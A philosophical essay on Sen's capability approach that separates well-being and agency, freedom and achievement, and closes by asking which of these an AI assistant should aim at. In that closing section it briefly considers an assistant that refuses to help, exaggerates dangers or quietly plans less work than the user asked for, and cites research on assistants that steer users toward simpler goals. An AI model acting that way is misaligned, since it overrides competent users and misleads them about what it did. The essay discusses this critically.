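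Sen discusses a similar case in *Human Rights and Capabilities*. Natasha decides, after some thought, to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians of society force her to go out, Sen says they violate the process aspect of her freedom, even though she would have gone anyway. If they make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes, they also take away a substantial opportunity, because she would never have chosen that.

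The best-score reading of freedom works well for the shoes example. If the army made the doctor file papers in a barracks, which has a g of 1, her agency freedom would fall from 9 to 1. But the reading fails when the army orders her to do what she wants to do.

The options that the order took away could soon matter. The conscript and a volunteer both have an agency freedom of 9 on the day they arrive. Suppose that after six months the conscript's mother falls ill, so that going home now has a g of 9 and staying has a g of 3. Her agency freedom would fall to 3 because she has to stay, while a volunteer in the same position would still have 9 because she could go home.

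The conscript's agency achievement of 9 is doubtful too, like the forced voter's in Keleher's example. Keleher thinks any gain in the voter's well-being is likely to be offset or outweighed, since the voter may be glad she voted for her candidate but wish it hadn't happened that way. The conscripted doctor may feel the same about treating her patients, in which case her w is probably lower than 4.

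The doctor's well-being freedom falls only because a better life was available at home, so this measure won't always show that someone has lost the ability to refuse. For a colleague who would thrive at the clinic, work abroad could have the highest scores on both scales, 9 and 9. If the army conscripts her, all four of her measures stay at 9, although she can no longer refuse.

One way to repair the model is to treat working abroad by choice and working abroad under orders as different options, as Sen does with refined functionings. Giving the second a lower g then records a loss, if choosing for herself is something the colleague has reason to value. Someone must still decide how much lower to set g, and a lower g would not show that the army had treated her unfairly.

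### Whether more choice can make a person less free

The doctor wanted her new option, but Sen also considers choices that people would be better off without, in a section of *Inequality Reexamined* headed "Freedom and Disadvantageous Choices". In a passage that Keleher quotes, Sen suggests that we may misjudge a person's freedom if we count the trivial options she has gained and overlook that she has lost the option of "leading a peaceful and unbothered life".

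Suppose the hospital replaces Ruth's fixed rota with a system in which nurses bid for every shift and break. She could now work any of several thousand rotas instead of one, but she spends an hour a night bidding and hates it. She is clearly worse off, but it is less clear whether she has lost freedom or only well-being.

Her well-being freedom depends on whether she can still live as she did before. If she can press a button to get her old rota back, and nobody bothers her afterwards, she still has every option she used to have. If she keeps bidding anyway and loses sleep over it, her well-being achievement has fallen but her well-being freedom has not. Without that button, she can no longer have a fixed rota with a free evening. In the model, that evening might have had a w of 7, while the best evening under the new system has a w of 6. Her well-being freedom has then fallen even though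 she has far more options, and Sen is right to call this a loss of freedom.

She may also lose agency freedom, because she could have spent the hour of bidding on her campaign. Keleher concludes more generally that more control, especially over trivial matters, can reduce both agency freedom and well-being.

Sometimes even the button can't restore a person's earlier situation. Under the fixed rota, nobody could ask Ruth to give up her Christmas leave or blame her for having it. Once nurses can choose their shifts, a colleague with small children can ask her to swap. Ruth can still take the same days off, but only by refusing her colleague. Like the bystander at the river, she has gained the power to help someone but can no longer avoid choosing whether to do so.

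This argument could go too far. If every bad result of a choice counts as the loss of an option to live in peace, then every loss of well-being is also a loss of freedom, and the two measures can never diverge. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen discusses a related complaint from the political philosopher Susan Okin, who thought he tended "to overextend the concept of freedom" by applying it to things like good health and nourishment, until it seemed to cover everything of central value to people.

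Sen replied that he had never called being healthy or well nourished a freedom, only the opportunity to be so. The same distinction applies to Ruth. If she spends the evening bidding when she could press the button, she loses the peaceful evening but keeps the freedom to have one. Anyone who claims that she has lost freedom too has to name a life that she could lead before and can't lead now.

### Sacrifice, mistake and weakness of will

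When a person's well-being achievement is below her well-being freedom, she could be living better than she is. *Sen on well-being*, a commentary on *Commodities and Capabilities*, quotes a passage in which Sen gives two possible reasons for this gap. People may "muff" their opportunities, or they may sacrifice their own well-being for other goals. Weakness of will, in which a person judges one thing best but does another, is another possible reason.

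Ruth sleeps five hours on each of three nights, so a record of her sleep would show no difference between them. On Monday she stays up until one in the morning writing her speech for the public hearing. On Tuesday she stays up just as late preparing questions for a meeting that the hospital has cancelled, because she hasn't read the email about it. On Wednesday she watches videos on her phone until one, even though she told herself at ten and again at eleven to go to bed. She makes an informed sacrifice only on Monday, when she gives up sleep for something that she judges to be worth it and that helps the campaign.

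The doctor's scores distinguish the cases in the same way. In each row of the table, she has funding and could have gone to a well-run clinic, so her well-being freedom and agency freedom are both 9.

| What the doctor does | w | g | Well-being shortfall | Agency shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the well-run clinic, knowing what it will cost her | 4 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Joins a clinic that, unknown to her, has no medicines | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
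| Gives up her practice, then keeps putting off her application and drifts | 4 | 1 | 5 | 8 |

A shortfall is her freedom minus her achievement. Her well-being shortfall is 5 in every row, so someone who looked only at her well-being could not distinguish the sacrifice from the mistake. Her agency shortfall distinguishes the sacrifice from the other two cases. It doesn't distinguish the mistake from the weakness of will, because those differ in what she believed and judged at the time rather than in the result. That difference affects how someone could help her. Telling her about the medicines would have prevented the mistake. In the case of weakness of will, she already knows what she ought to do, and may be more grateful for a deadline or for a friend who sits down with her to fill in the form.

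An agency shortfall doesn't prove that a person chose badly. The well-run clinic could burn down a week after the doctor arrives, leaving her with a g of 1. Suppose she had known there was an even chance of this. The average of 9 and 1 is 5, which is higher than the 4 she could have had at home, so going was a reasonable gamble if the sizes of the scores are meaningful as well as their order. To tell a failed but informed sacrifice like hers from a mistake, we have to ask what the person could have known when choosing.

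Weakness of will can also leave a person better off. Suppose the doctor decides to go abroad, loses her nerve at the airport and returns to her practice, where her w is 8 and her g is 4. She is better off than she would have been abroad, but by her own judgment she has let herself down. Her brother would be relieved, and if he looked only at her well-being he would see nothing wrong.

Sen holds that when a person puts some goal above her own well-being, the decision can be seen as hers to make. He allows exceptions for special cases, such as mental dysfunction that may prevent people from thinking clearly enough about their priorities. Neither Ruth's unread email nor an ordinary late night with a phone is such a case. Her priorities were clear on both nights, but she failed to act on them.

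A real sacrifice can also include some waste. Suppose a second clinic abroad does the same work but gives its staff safe housing, so its w is 6 and its g is slightly above 9, because the doctor's own safety is among her goals. If she knows about this clinic and still picks the harsher one, she gives up two points of well-being for nothing. A friend could point this out without questioning her goals, since the second clinic serves them at least as well. Similarly, Ruth's late nights may be necessary to keep the ward open, but she may not need to leave her back untreated if the clinic can see her in her lunch hour.

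## Which of the four other people have a duty to promote

Sen thinks Ruth's doctor, her employer, the town council and her fellow campaigners should not all use the same measure to decide what they owe her. In *Inequality Reexamined*, he argues that the right one depends on the purpose of the assessment and on who is making it.

### How the purpose selects the measure

In *Reasoning about Development*, Wells (2013) quotes Sen's Dewey Lectures, which describe two ways of seeing the same person. As an agent she is "a doer and a judge", and from the perspective of well-being she is a beneficiary whose interests others have to consider. Wells compares Sen's method to an astronomer trying different filters on a telescope. Each filter makes some stars easier to examine, and none is the correct one.

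Sen's example is the fast that Mohandas Gandhi began in 1932 against untouchability and a British plan for separate electorates. Gandhi was poorly nourished, which concerns his well-being achievement, but he had chosen to fast, which concerns his well-being freedom. His agency freedom let him put a moral cause ahead of his health, and his agency achievement was a short-lived rapprochement with his political rival B. R. Ambedkar. A prison doctor would need to know about Gandhi's nourishment, while a historian of the movement would care more about the rapprochement.

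In public policy, Sen argues, a society may accept some responsibility for a person's well-being, especially when it is in danger of falling very low, without taking an equal interest in her other goals. Those goals may still matter most when she decides how to spend her own life.

This flexibility is easy to abuse. A hospital board that wants to close the maternity ward could say that it is judging Ruth's situation only by her well-being, and that the closure will improve it because she will get more sleep. To rule this out, Sen needs reasons for matching each measure with a purpose.

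### Food and the monument

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, calls a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it relies only on the preferences of those affected, and objective otherwise. He describes a man who would forgo a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon holds that the man's willingness to go hungry doesn't make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help with getting food. Under a subjective standard, anyone who owes the man help with food would owe him at least as much help with the monument, because he cares more about the monument.

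Suppose a charity can afford either bricks for this man or a week's food for another man, who is just as hungry but has no great project. If the first man wants the bricks more than the second wants the food, then by a subjective standard the charity should buy the bricks, but most people would buy the food.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel draws a similar line in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). If he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, he has a strong reason to try, but other people have little reason to care whether he gets to the top. Still, if the man who wants a monument would be miserable without it, others have a reason to relieve his misery. That reason concerns his well-being, and they may find an easier way to relieve his misery than helping with the monument.

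Nagel's contrast describes the common judgment better than it explains it. One explanation appeals to responsibility. Sen (1992) observes in *Responsibility and Fairness* that Rawls and other theorists of justice hold people responsible for what they can control. The man can build a smaller monument, but he can't decide to need less food. If claims grew with desire, people with modest plans would have to pay for other people's grand ones. The man may reply that his god commands a large monument, so he has no choice. This weakens the argument from control but doesn't show why people who worship other gods should pay.

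A better explanation is that people who disagree about how to live need a standard they can all accept. The man's neighbours may think his monument pointless or blasphemous, but they all understand why somebody needs to eat. Scanlon considers this idea, in which people construct an objective standard to settle claims on one another, and the standard need not be a complete account of what makes a life go well.

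A critic may call the result paternalistic, because if the monument matters more to the man, it should arguably matter more to anyone concerned for him. But his neighbours can agree that he has more reason to build than to eat, and they needn't tell him to do otherwise. They disagree with him only about what he can demand from them. Scanlon himself thought the arguments for objective standards "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". They would be circular, for example, if we called food more urgent because it contributes more to well-being, but had chosen our idea of well-being to fit the claims we already found urgent.

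The man's neighbours have given him the opportunity to eat even if he sells their food to buy bricks. They may still have to keep him from dying, as they would anyone, but they don't have to replace the food every week so that he can go on building.

Ruth's goal differs from his because the ward serves women in labour, who have an urgent claim to safe care. The council may therefore have a duty to these women to keep the ward open. Ruth's devotion adds little to the case, since the council would owe them the same duty even if she had never heard of the closure.

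### Opportunities for adults and results for children

So far, the argument favours well-being over agency in claims for help, but it leaves open whether others owe Ruth a healthy back or only the chance to have one.

Sen thinks other people have a duty to give competent adults the chance to achieve well-being. If social arrangements give a responsible adult as much freedom as anyone else and she wastes her opportunities, he thinks there may be no injustice in her ending up worse off. The health service should therefore offer Ruth treatment at a time and price she can manage, but it need not make sure she has it. She may have a good reason to wait, and a service that insisted on results would have to force treatment on her when she refused.

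Doctors apply the same principle to hunger strikers. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta, adopted in 1991 and revised since, calls forcible feeding ethically unacceptable. A prison must keep offering the striker food even if she refuses it.

We can hold a person responsible for missing an opportunity only if the opportunity was real. Sen mentions people who lack information, and people whose upbringing has left them without the courage to choose an option formally open to them. It would be unfair to assess such a person as if she had a choice. Ruth also has no real opportunity for treatment if the clinic opens only during her shifts.

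Sen also does not want governments to equalize well-being freedom by every available means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of life expectancy. Women generally live longer than men in the same circumstances, largely for biological reasons, so a government that aimed only to equalize the capability for long life would give men more health care. Sen rejects this as unfair to women.

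When a person can't yet choose, others have a duty to promote that person's well-being achievement, rather than only their well-being freedom. A parent has to feed a baby, not just put a meal within reach. In an interview reported by Saito (2003) in *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach to Education*, Sen discussed a child who refuses a measles vaccination. He argued that adults should consider the freedom the child will have when grown up as well as the child's freedom now. On this view, a parent aims at a result today partly to protect the child's choices later.

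That justification fails for someone who will never be able to make the decision, such as a woman with advanced dementia who needs an operation. Her carers must aim at her well-being for its own sake. They should still let her make the choices she can, since she may know which cardigan she wants even if she can't weigh the risks of surgery.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses a harder case. Margo has Alzheimer's disease and seems to enjoy her days. Dworkin imagines that, while she was well, she signed a document refusing treatment for any serious illness she might get later. He thinks her doctors should follow it. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that they should attend to Margo as she is now, happy and with no wish to die. In Sen's terms, Dworkin gives priority to the goals Margo adopted when she could judge them, and Dresser to her present well-being.

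Ruth's friends still can't declare her incompetent just because they dislike her decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, the law in England and Wales presumes that adults can decide for themselves, and an unwise decision alone does not prove otherwise. If neglecting a bad back proved incapacity, the rule about competent adults would protect only people who took good care of themselves.

### Helping and not interfering

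Agency freedom mostly gives other people duties not to interfere with a person's projects, rather than duties to assist by giving time, money or effort. Other people have a duty not to knock down the monument builder's monument, for example, but they don't have to supply the bricks.

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004), Sen uses the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York to explain the two kinds of duty. Her attacker violated a strict duty that everyone owes to everyone. Neighbours who heard her and did nothing failed in a looser duty to consider seriously what they could reasonably do to help. Later research found that newspapers had exaggerated the number of witnesses, but the distinction doesn't depend on the number.

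For Ruth, the duty of non-interference means that the hospital may not sack her for collecting signatures, and that a supporter of the closure may not steal her leaflets. But the supporter may still speak against her at the hearing, and the board may listen to both of them and vote to close the ward. Ruth would then fail in her most important goal, but no one would have wronged her. So she has a claim to the freedom to pursue the goal, but not to agency achievement.

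This explains what is troubling about the brother who blocked the doctor's trip abroad. He had no duty to pay for it, but he went out of his way to stop her. The claim has limits, since some people's goals threaten others. Someone whose considered aim is his enemies' death can't complain of unjust interference when the police take away his gun.

Some people need more than to be left alone. Sen's landless labourers, for example, can starve although nobody interferes with them. A review of *Inequality Reexamined* in the New York Review of Books gives the example of people infected with parasites such as tapeworm, who may have every legal right but still need somebody to provide medicine.

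Some people also have duties to assist agency. Ruth's fellow campaigners have promised to share the work, so they owe her help as well as non-interference. A town that invites objections to a closure has to pay for a hall and let people speak in it. The council has a duty to fund the general conditions under which citizens can campaign for whatever they like, though not to make Ruth's campaign succeed. The monument builder has the same claim, since he too may hold a meeting and ask for donations.

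### Care and respect

The philosopher Stephen Darwall connects these duties with two attitudes. In *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), he argues that what is good for a person is what someone who cares for her should want for her own sake. Someone who cares for her therefore wants what is good for her even when she gives it no weight herself. For example, a severely depressed man may not want to get better because he thinks he isn't worth the trouble, but a friend who cares about him will still want him to.

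Respect concerns a person's will. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall treats it as recognition of her authority to make demands on others, including the demand that they leave certain decisions to her. Parents may override a toddler who refuses a healthy food without disrespecting the child. If they tried to do the same to their middle-aged daughter, she could tell them that what she eats is her business, and she would be right even if the food would do her good.

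Suppose Ruth's sister hides the car keys on the evening of the hearing so that Ruth will rest. She may be acting out of care, and she may be right that Ruth's back needs the rest. John Stuart Mill argued against paternalism partly on the ground that people usually know their own interests best, but that argument loses its force if the sister knows better this time. Darwall can explain why Ruth still has a complaint. Her sister made a decision that was Ruth's to make, and being right about Ruth's back doesn't give her the authority to make it.

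Care and respect don't correspond exactly to assisting and not interfering. The hospital's director may dislike Ruth and still owe her a fair hearing, which takes some effort to provide. A poor patient can demand treatment as a right without asking anyone to be fond of her. People can often show both attitudes together. For example, the sister could drive Ruth to the hearing and bring a cushion for the chair.

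### Whether the capability approach is paternalist

The view so far is that public bodies should provide well-being freedom and let adults decide how to use it. In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, Carter (2014) asks whether this view avoids paternalism. He examines three accounts of how the value of capabilities relates to the value of functionings, and argues that capability theorists seem to move back and forth between them because they want two conflicting things.

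Advocates of the capability approach want to avoid paternalism, so they emphasize capabilities. A government that promotes the opportunity to be healthy leaves Ruth free to neglect her back. They also want to avoid fetishism, the mistake of valuing a means as if it were the end, which Sen found in Rawls's treatment of goods. This second aim leads back to functionings. If the opportunity to be healthy is valuable because health is, a government that provides it has already judged that health is good for Ruth.

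Carter argues that a fourth account would remove all paternalism. It would include the "non-specific" value of freedom, the value of having options, whatever they are. A government acting on that value would have no reason to prefer a clinic to a brickyard on the ground that health is better for people than monuments.

Paternalism in the narrow sense requires interfering with a person's choice against her will, and the best reply to that charge is that a clinic Ruth can refuse to use doesn't interfere with her choice. Carter is concerned with something wider, the judgment about good lives behind the decision to build a clinic. But the monument case provides a reason for choosing the clinic that doesn't depend on judging how Ruth should live. Public money comes from other people, who have more reason to meet a claim to treatment than a claim to bricks for a monument. Carter says that any reasons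 for rejecting his fourth account come from outside the capability approach. This one does, since it concerns what people can demand of one another, but that doesn't weaken it.

Sen would also leave the choice of priorities to the people concerned, and he argues that they don't need to agree on everything. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four groups value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. One policy yields one unit of literacy and two of health, and another yields two of literacy and one of health. In units of health, the first group values these policies at 2.5 and 2, and the fourth at 2.2 and 1.4. All four groups prefer the first policy, so they can adopt it without agreeing on the exact weight of literacy. But a vote can still impose the majority's priorities on a minority, and democratic approval wouldn't make it acceptable to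 force treatment on Ruth.

The approach is more open to the charge of paternalism where governments promote functionings directly. *Capability Paternalism* (Claassen 2014) examines the claim that they will do so only in exceptional cases. Nussbaum, for example, allows it for children, and wants governments to treat adults with dignity rather than merely offer them the option. Claassen argues that some of the exceptions could grow. Ruth's opportunity to be healthy at sixty may depend on what she does about her back at forty. A government that had to guarantee her capabilities throughout her life would then have a reason to compel treatment now, and could give the same reason for controlling her exercise, diet and sleep.

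Sen's argument about the child's vaccination has this form, so defenders need to explain why it doesn't also apply to adults. They can say that a competent adult has the authority to give up some of her own future opportunities, as she does whenever she chooses one career over another. They must then accept that the duty is to offer people a fair chance of keeping their capabilities, rather than to guarantee that they always have them.

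### Goals shaped by deprivation

Deferring to adults seems less attractive when hardship has led them to want very little. Sen's examples include the landless labourer at the edge of subsistence and the "subdued and subjugated housewife reconciled to her role and her fate". In *Commodities and Capabilities*, he cites a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but only 2.5 per cent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. The figures don't show exactly how ill anyone was, but they suggest it is risky to decide who needs a doctor by asking who complains.

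If respecting agency means giving people only what they already ask for, it will entrench deprivation. A bullied nurse who wants only a quiet shift will get no complaints procedure, and without one she may never learn to want more. But we can refuse to force people to change without letting their present wishes determine what others owe them.

Sen's answer combines these two ideas. By his measure of well-being, a widow's acceptance of her illness doesn't make her well. He also expects education, paid work and public discussion to help people examine goals they have never questioned. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he presents women as active agents of such change rather than passive recipients of help.

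Nussbaum relies more on her list of central capabilities, which she wants governments to secure whether or not people currently desire them. In *Women and Human Development*, she describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about their situation before a government programme brought them together to discuss it. Afterwards they began demanding water, electricity and visits from a health worker. Nussbaum adds that people who gain a central capability, such as literacy, rarely want to lose it.

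Such changes are good evidence that the earlier contentment depended on what the women knew and thought possible. They aren't conclusive, because successful indoctrination would also leave people endorsing their new desires. It matters whether the women changed their minds at a meeting where they learned what other villages have and were free to disagree, or at one where officials told them what to want. Nussbaum can also appeal to the value of clean water itself, which doesn't depend on anyone's change of mind.

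Critics object that the diagnosis insults the people it describes. Someone who dismisses a woman's preferences as adaptive may go on to dismiss her ability to reason, and then feel entitled to decide for her. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who wear the veil. They complained that it was hot and got in their way, but also saw advantages in it, including their standing in the community. Narayan sees them as bargaining with few good options, rather than as dupes or mere prisoners of their culture.

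The same behaviour can have different explanations. A wife who eats last may believe that she needs less food than her husband. She may know that she is undernourished but expect a beating if she eats first, or she may be saving food for a sick child. Only in the first case has deprivation distorted her view of her own needs. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that adaptation is usually selective, so people who have adapted to one hardship can still reason well about the rest of their lives. She wants development workers to treat a diagnosis of adaptive preferences as a suspicion to discuss with the people concerned.

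The objection defeats any attempt to justify coercion by appealing to adaptive preferences, but it is much weaker against offering people more. In all three cases the wife benefits from a larger food supply and somewhere safe to go, and others can provide these without first settling what is wrong with her thinking. The bullied nurse's hospital can likewise set up a complaints procedure and protect those who use it. If she still prefers a quiet shift to making a complaint, her colleagues should not press her.

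### Agency as the basis of justice

The answers so far base claims for help mainly on well-being. The philosopher Rutger Claassen, who raised the worry about expanding exceptions, proposes to start from agency instead. In *Capabilities in a Just Society* (2018), he looks for an alternative to both Nussbaum's list and Sen's reliance on public reasoning. He thinks the list depends too much on a view of the good life, and that relying on public reasoning gives citizens too little guidance about what justice requires. In his theory, people have a claim of justice to the capabilities they need to be agents.

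The agency Claassen has in mind is navigational agency, his term for the ability to move freely and autonomously between social practices such as nursing, marriage or a religion. People need this as well as agency within each practice, where they follow its norms. Ruth exercises navigational agency when she takes up campaigning, and would exercise it again if she gave up nursing. For this she needs education, health, enough to live on and legal protection against people who would stop her from making such changes.

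This differs from promoting agency achievement in Sen's sense, because Claassen's theory supports the ability to form and pursue goals but gives nobody a claim to achieve them. It therefore leads to Scanlon's conclusion about the monument. A starving man has a claim to food because he can't make many choices without it, but he can be a full agent without a monument. The theory also gives governments a reason to help people whose goals have been shaped by deprivation, since a woman who has never been able to consider another way of life lacks navigational agency even if she is content.

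The drawback is that well-being counts only when it affects agency. Suppose Ruth's back hurts every day but never stops her from working, campaigning or changing her plans. Most people would still think that a health service should treat her back simply because it hurts. The case of the woman with advanced dementia is a more serious problem. She will not regain the ability to move between practices, so a theory based only on that ability can't explain why others must keep her comfortable. Claassen can add a separate duty of care for people in her position, but that duty would be based on their well-being.

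## What an AI assistant would aim at under each of the four

A doctor, an employer and a town council can each attend to the part of Ruth's life that concerns them. An AI assistant has no such fixed role, since people may ask it about both a bad back and a campaign speech. Its developers therefore have to decide which of Sen's four measures it should try to improve.

Suppose Owen, who has a full-time office job, is writing a history of the coal mine where his grandfather worked. He wants to finish it by 1 March, ten weeks away, so that the last surviving miners can read it. He asks an assistant for a writing schedule that leaves him four hours' sleep a night.

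| Target | What the assistant tries to improve | A likely answer to Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being achievement | How well his own life goes | A schedule with seven hours' sleep that ends in May, and some pressure to accept it |
| Well-being freedom | His real opportunity to have a life that goes well | The schedule he asked for, with the risks, some alternatives and an easy way to stop |
| Agency achievement | How far his considered goals are realized | Whatever plan is most likely to get the book to the miners in time |
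| Agency freedom | His power to bring about his goals, including any he adopts later | Help with the routine work, with the important decisions left to him |

Developers train an assistant partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The score is called the training signal. To train an assistant to aim at any of the four, developers need a way to estimate it and turn the estimate into a score.

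### Well-being achievement

The assistant first has to predict what ten weeks of short nights would do to Owen's health and concentration. It can predict much of this from sleep research. Whether the finished book would make up for the damage depends on what makes a life go well. A developer who equates well-being with pleasant feelings would consider only how Owen feels during the ten weeks and afterwards. One who follows Raz would also count the book as a success that improves Owen's life, and might end up with an assistant that simply writes out the four-hour schedule.

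For a training signal, developers could ask users some weeks later how they are sleeping and feeling. This is slow, and Owen's reply will depend on his job and family as well as the schedule. A rating at the end of the conversation is quicker, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Follow-up reports can mislead too, because an assistant could make Owen more content by persuading him that nobody will read his book. His answers would then hide a loss, much as cheerfulness did for Sen's disabled man.

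Even with a good estimate, the assistant would have to do something when Owen disagreed with it. It could refuse to help, exaggerate the dangers or quietly plan less writing than he asked for. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a formal account of beneficial AI based on Sen and Nussbaum, and set out when overriding a competent adult is justified. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards a downtown train, and the other pulls him off it. They think this is justified because it meets four conditions:

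- The friend knows what the man would choose, given the man's own values.
- The man is unaware of a fact that would change his choice.
- There is no time to tell him.
- Being pulled off the train is no worse for him than the risks of staying on it.

A friend who stopped the whole train from leaving would fail the last condition. An assistant that overrode Owen would usually fail the second and third. He knows how little he would sleep, and if he has missed something, an assistant that is already talking to him can tell him. London and Heidari allow restrictions that people place on themselves, such as software that blocks a user's messages when he is drunk. At noon, Owen could ask the assistant to close the manuscript at two in the morning, whatever he says by then. London and Heidari want AI systems to avoid paternalism wherever possible, partly because a system's estimate of what someone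 values will often be wrong.

### Well-being freedom

An assistant that aims at well-being freedom has to keep good lives within Owen's reach and make sure he knows about them, but it doesn't have to get him to bed. London and Heidari treat information as one of a person's resources and add social conditions to Sen's formula for functionings. Suppose Owen's employer grants unpaid leave, but he doesn't know. Telling him gives him the opportunity to finish by March and still sleep seven hours, without taking away any option he had before.

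The assistant also has to estimate whether Owen could actually take such an option. Unpaid leave, for example, doesn't help him if he couldn't pay the rent while taking it. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, argue that anyone assessing an AI tool should look at the personal, social and environmental conditions that let people use it. A longer list of options isn't always better, so the developers also need a view about which options are good, though they can leave Owen to choose among them.

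London and Heidari base this view on Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities and set a minimum level for each. A person's "real freedom" is the set of available lives that meet all the minimums. Their first condition for a permissible interaction is that it must leave the person at least one such life. Four hours' sleep may put Owen below the minimum for bodily health, but he still has real freedom as long as he could sleep properly if he chose. They discuss a similar case of someone who could take time off but works long hours because the job is fulfilling. Respect for that person's plans counts against forcing a rest. They would judge the case differently if the person had to work those hours to survive.

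Their second condition protects the plans a person values most. They don't assume that one number can measure how good a life is, so a plan may be better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose Owen rates his plans by what they mean for his writing and for his family life:

| Plan | Writing | Family life |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours' sleep, finish in March | 9 | 3 |
| Seven hours' sleep, finish in May | 6 | 7 |
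| Give up the book | 1 | 6 |

The May plan is better than giving up in both respects, so Owen would lose little if giving up became impossible. Neither the March plan nor the May plan is better than the other in both respects, and London and Heidari hold that the choice between them is his to make. An assistant that locked him out of the manuscript at midnight without his consent would remove the March plan and violate the condition. Merely declining to write the schedule probably wouldn't violate it, because he could draw one up himself.

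The ratings in this model apply only to Owen's functionings. Being a published author easily counts as one, but the model has no separate place for agency goals such as getting the book to the old miners.

A training signal for well-being freedom has to rely on indirect evidence, since nobody can observe the lives Owen doesn't choose. Developers could ask users which alternatives they knew about and whether they could have taken them, then reward the assistant when users knew of more good ones. An assistant trained this way might attach half a dozen alternatives to every answer, and Owen would spend his evening reading about writing retreats and dictation software. It could also score very well even if Owen never wrote the book. London and Heidari want to give ethicists and engineers a common vocabulary, and they don't propose to program their conditions into AI systems.

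### Agency achievement

Agency achievement is the closest of the four targets to doing what the user asks, which is what most people expect of an assistant. Developers can score an answer by whether it follows the instructions, but the assistant also has to estimate what the user is trying to bring about, because an instruction can differ from the goal behind it. Owen asked for a schedule because he wants the miners to read the book. If several of them have lost their sight, recordings of the finished chapters might serve that goal better than any schedule.

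Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this problem in 2016 as an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The machine starts with several guesses about the person's goal, revises them as it watches the person act, and picks the action with the best expected payoff. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) treats ordinary training on human preferences as a special case, in which people act only to give the machine information about the payoff.

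Suppose the assistant thinks Owen's date is equally likely to be fixed, because one of the miners is dying, or only a target. The invented payoffs below measure how well each answer serves Owen's own goals, including his health to the extent that he values it. Asking him a question subtracts one point for the interruption, but the assistant then gives the better answer.

| Answer | Payoff if the date is fixed | Payoff if it is flexible | Expected payoff |
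|---|---|---|---|
| Four-hour schedule | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Seven-hour schedule ending in May | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Ask about the date first | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |

The assistant should ask. If it were already 95% sure that the date was fixed, the four-hour schedule would have an expected payoff of 9.65, compared with 8.95 for asking, so it should go ahead without asking. Assistance games are attractive partly because they give the machine a reason to consult people when it is unsure of their goals, so nobody has to program a separate rule about when to ask.

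What the assistant learns from behaviour depends on its model of people. Suppose it gives Owen the schedule and he goes to bed early on the first night. The assistant assumes that people with a fixed date go to bed early one night in five, and people with a flexible date three nights in five. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the date is fixed falls from 50% to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. But perhaps people with a fixed date are exhausted and go to bed early half the time. The probability then falls only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.6), or about 45%. An assistant with the first model could mistake tiredness for a change of priorities and start planning for May.

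London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values from the passing preferences that sometimes guide a choice, and call it a breakdown of agency when the two diverge in an important decision. An assistant can't tell the two apart from Owen's bedtimes alone. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object more broadly that assistance games require the person to have a true utility function, meaning a fixed measure of how much they value each outcome, and the machine to be able to identify it. They doubt that a machine can rely on either condition, because people's goals change and different goals can explain the same behaviour.

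Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences represent people's underlying values poorly, and that a reasonable person need not be able to rank every pair of outcomes. They propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good human editor, for example, helps an author meet his deadline but tells him when the chapters are getting worse. An assistant with a standard like this would not need a complete ranking of Owen's wishes. The people negotiating the standard would then face the difficult choice of how much an assistant should care about its users' sleep.

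A capable assistant could also write most of the book. If Owen only wants an accurate history in the miners' hands by March, that would give him realized agency success and a full night's sleep. But if he wants to have written it himself, like the climber who wants to reach the summit on foot, having the assistant write it would defeat his purpose. A training signal that rewards finished tasks pushes the assistant towards taking over. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) proposes training AI systems to fit their answers to how far the user has got. If a user were still deciding how to frame his main ideas, the assistant would ask about the story he wants to tell, and it would write a draft only once he had a full outline.

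### Whether serving people's intentions wears down their agency

So far Owen's goals have been fixed and the assistant has tried to find them. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that assistants also change people's goals. A system rewarded for satisfying people's intentions can score well by serving a complicated goal, or by steering people towards simpler goals that are easier to satisfy. It may steer them this way without deceiving anyone or seeking power.

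Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the claim with a simulation. A person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, while random outside influences slightly change how much the person values each one. Without an AI, the person chooses all four about equally often over 10,000 steps. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation raises that action's value by 1/200 of the size of the random influences, and the person ends up choosing one action almost all the time. The effect is weaker, but still present, when the AI never updates its first estimate of the person's values.

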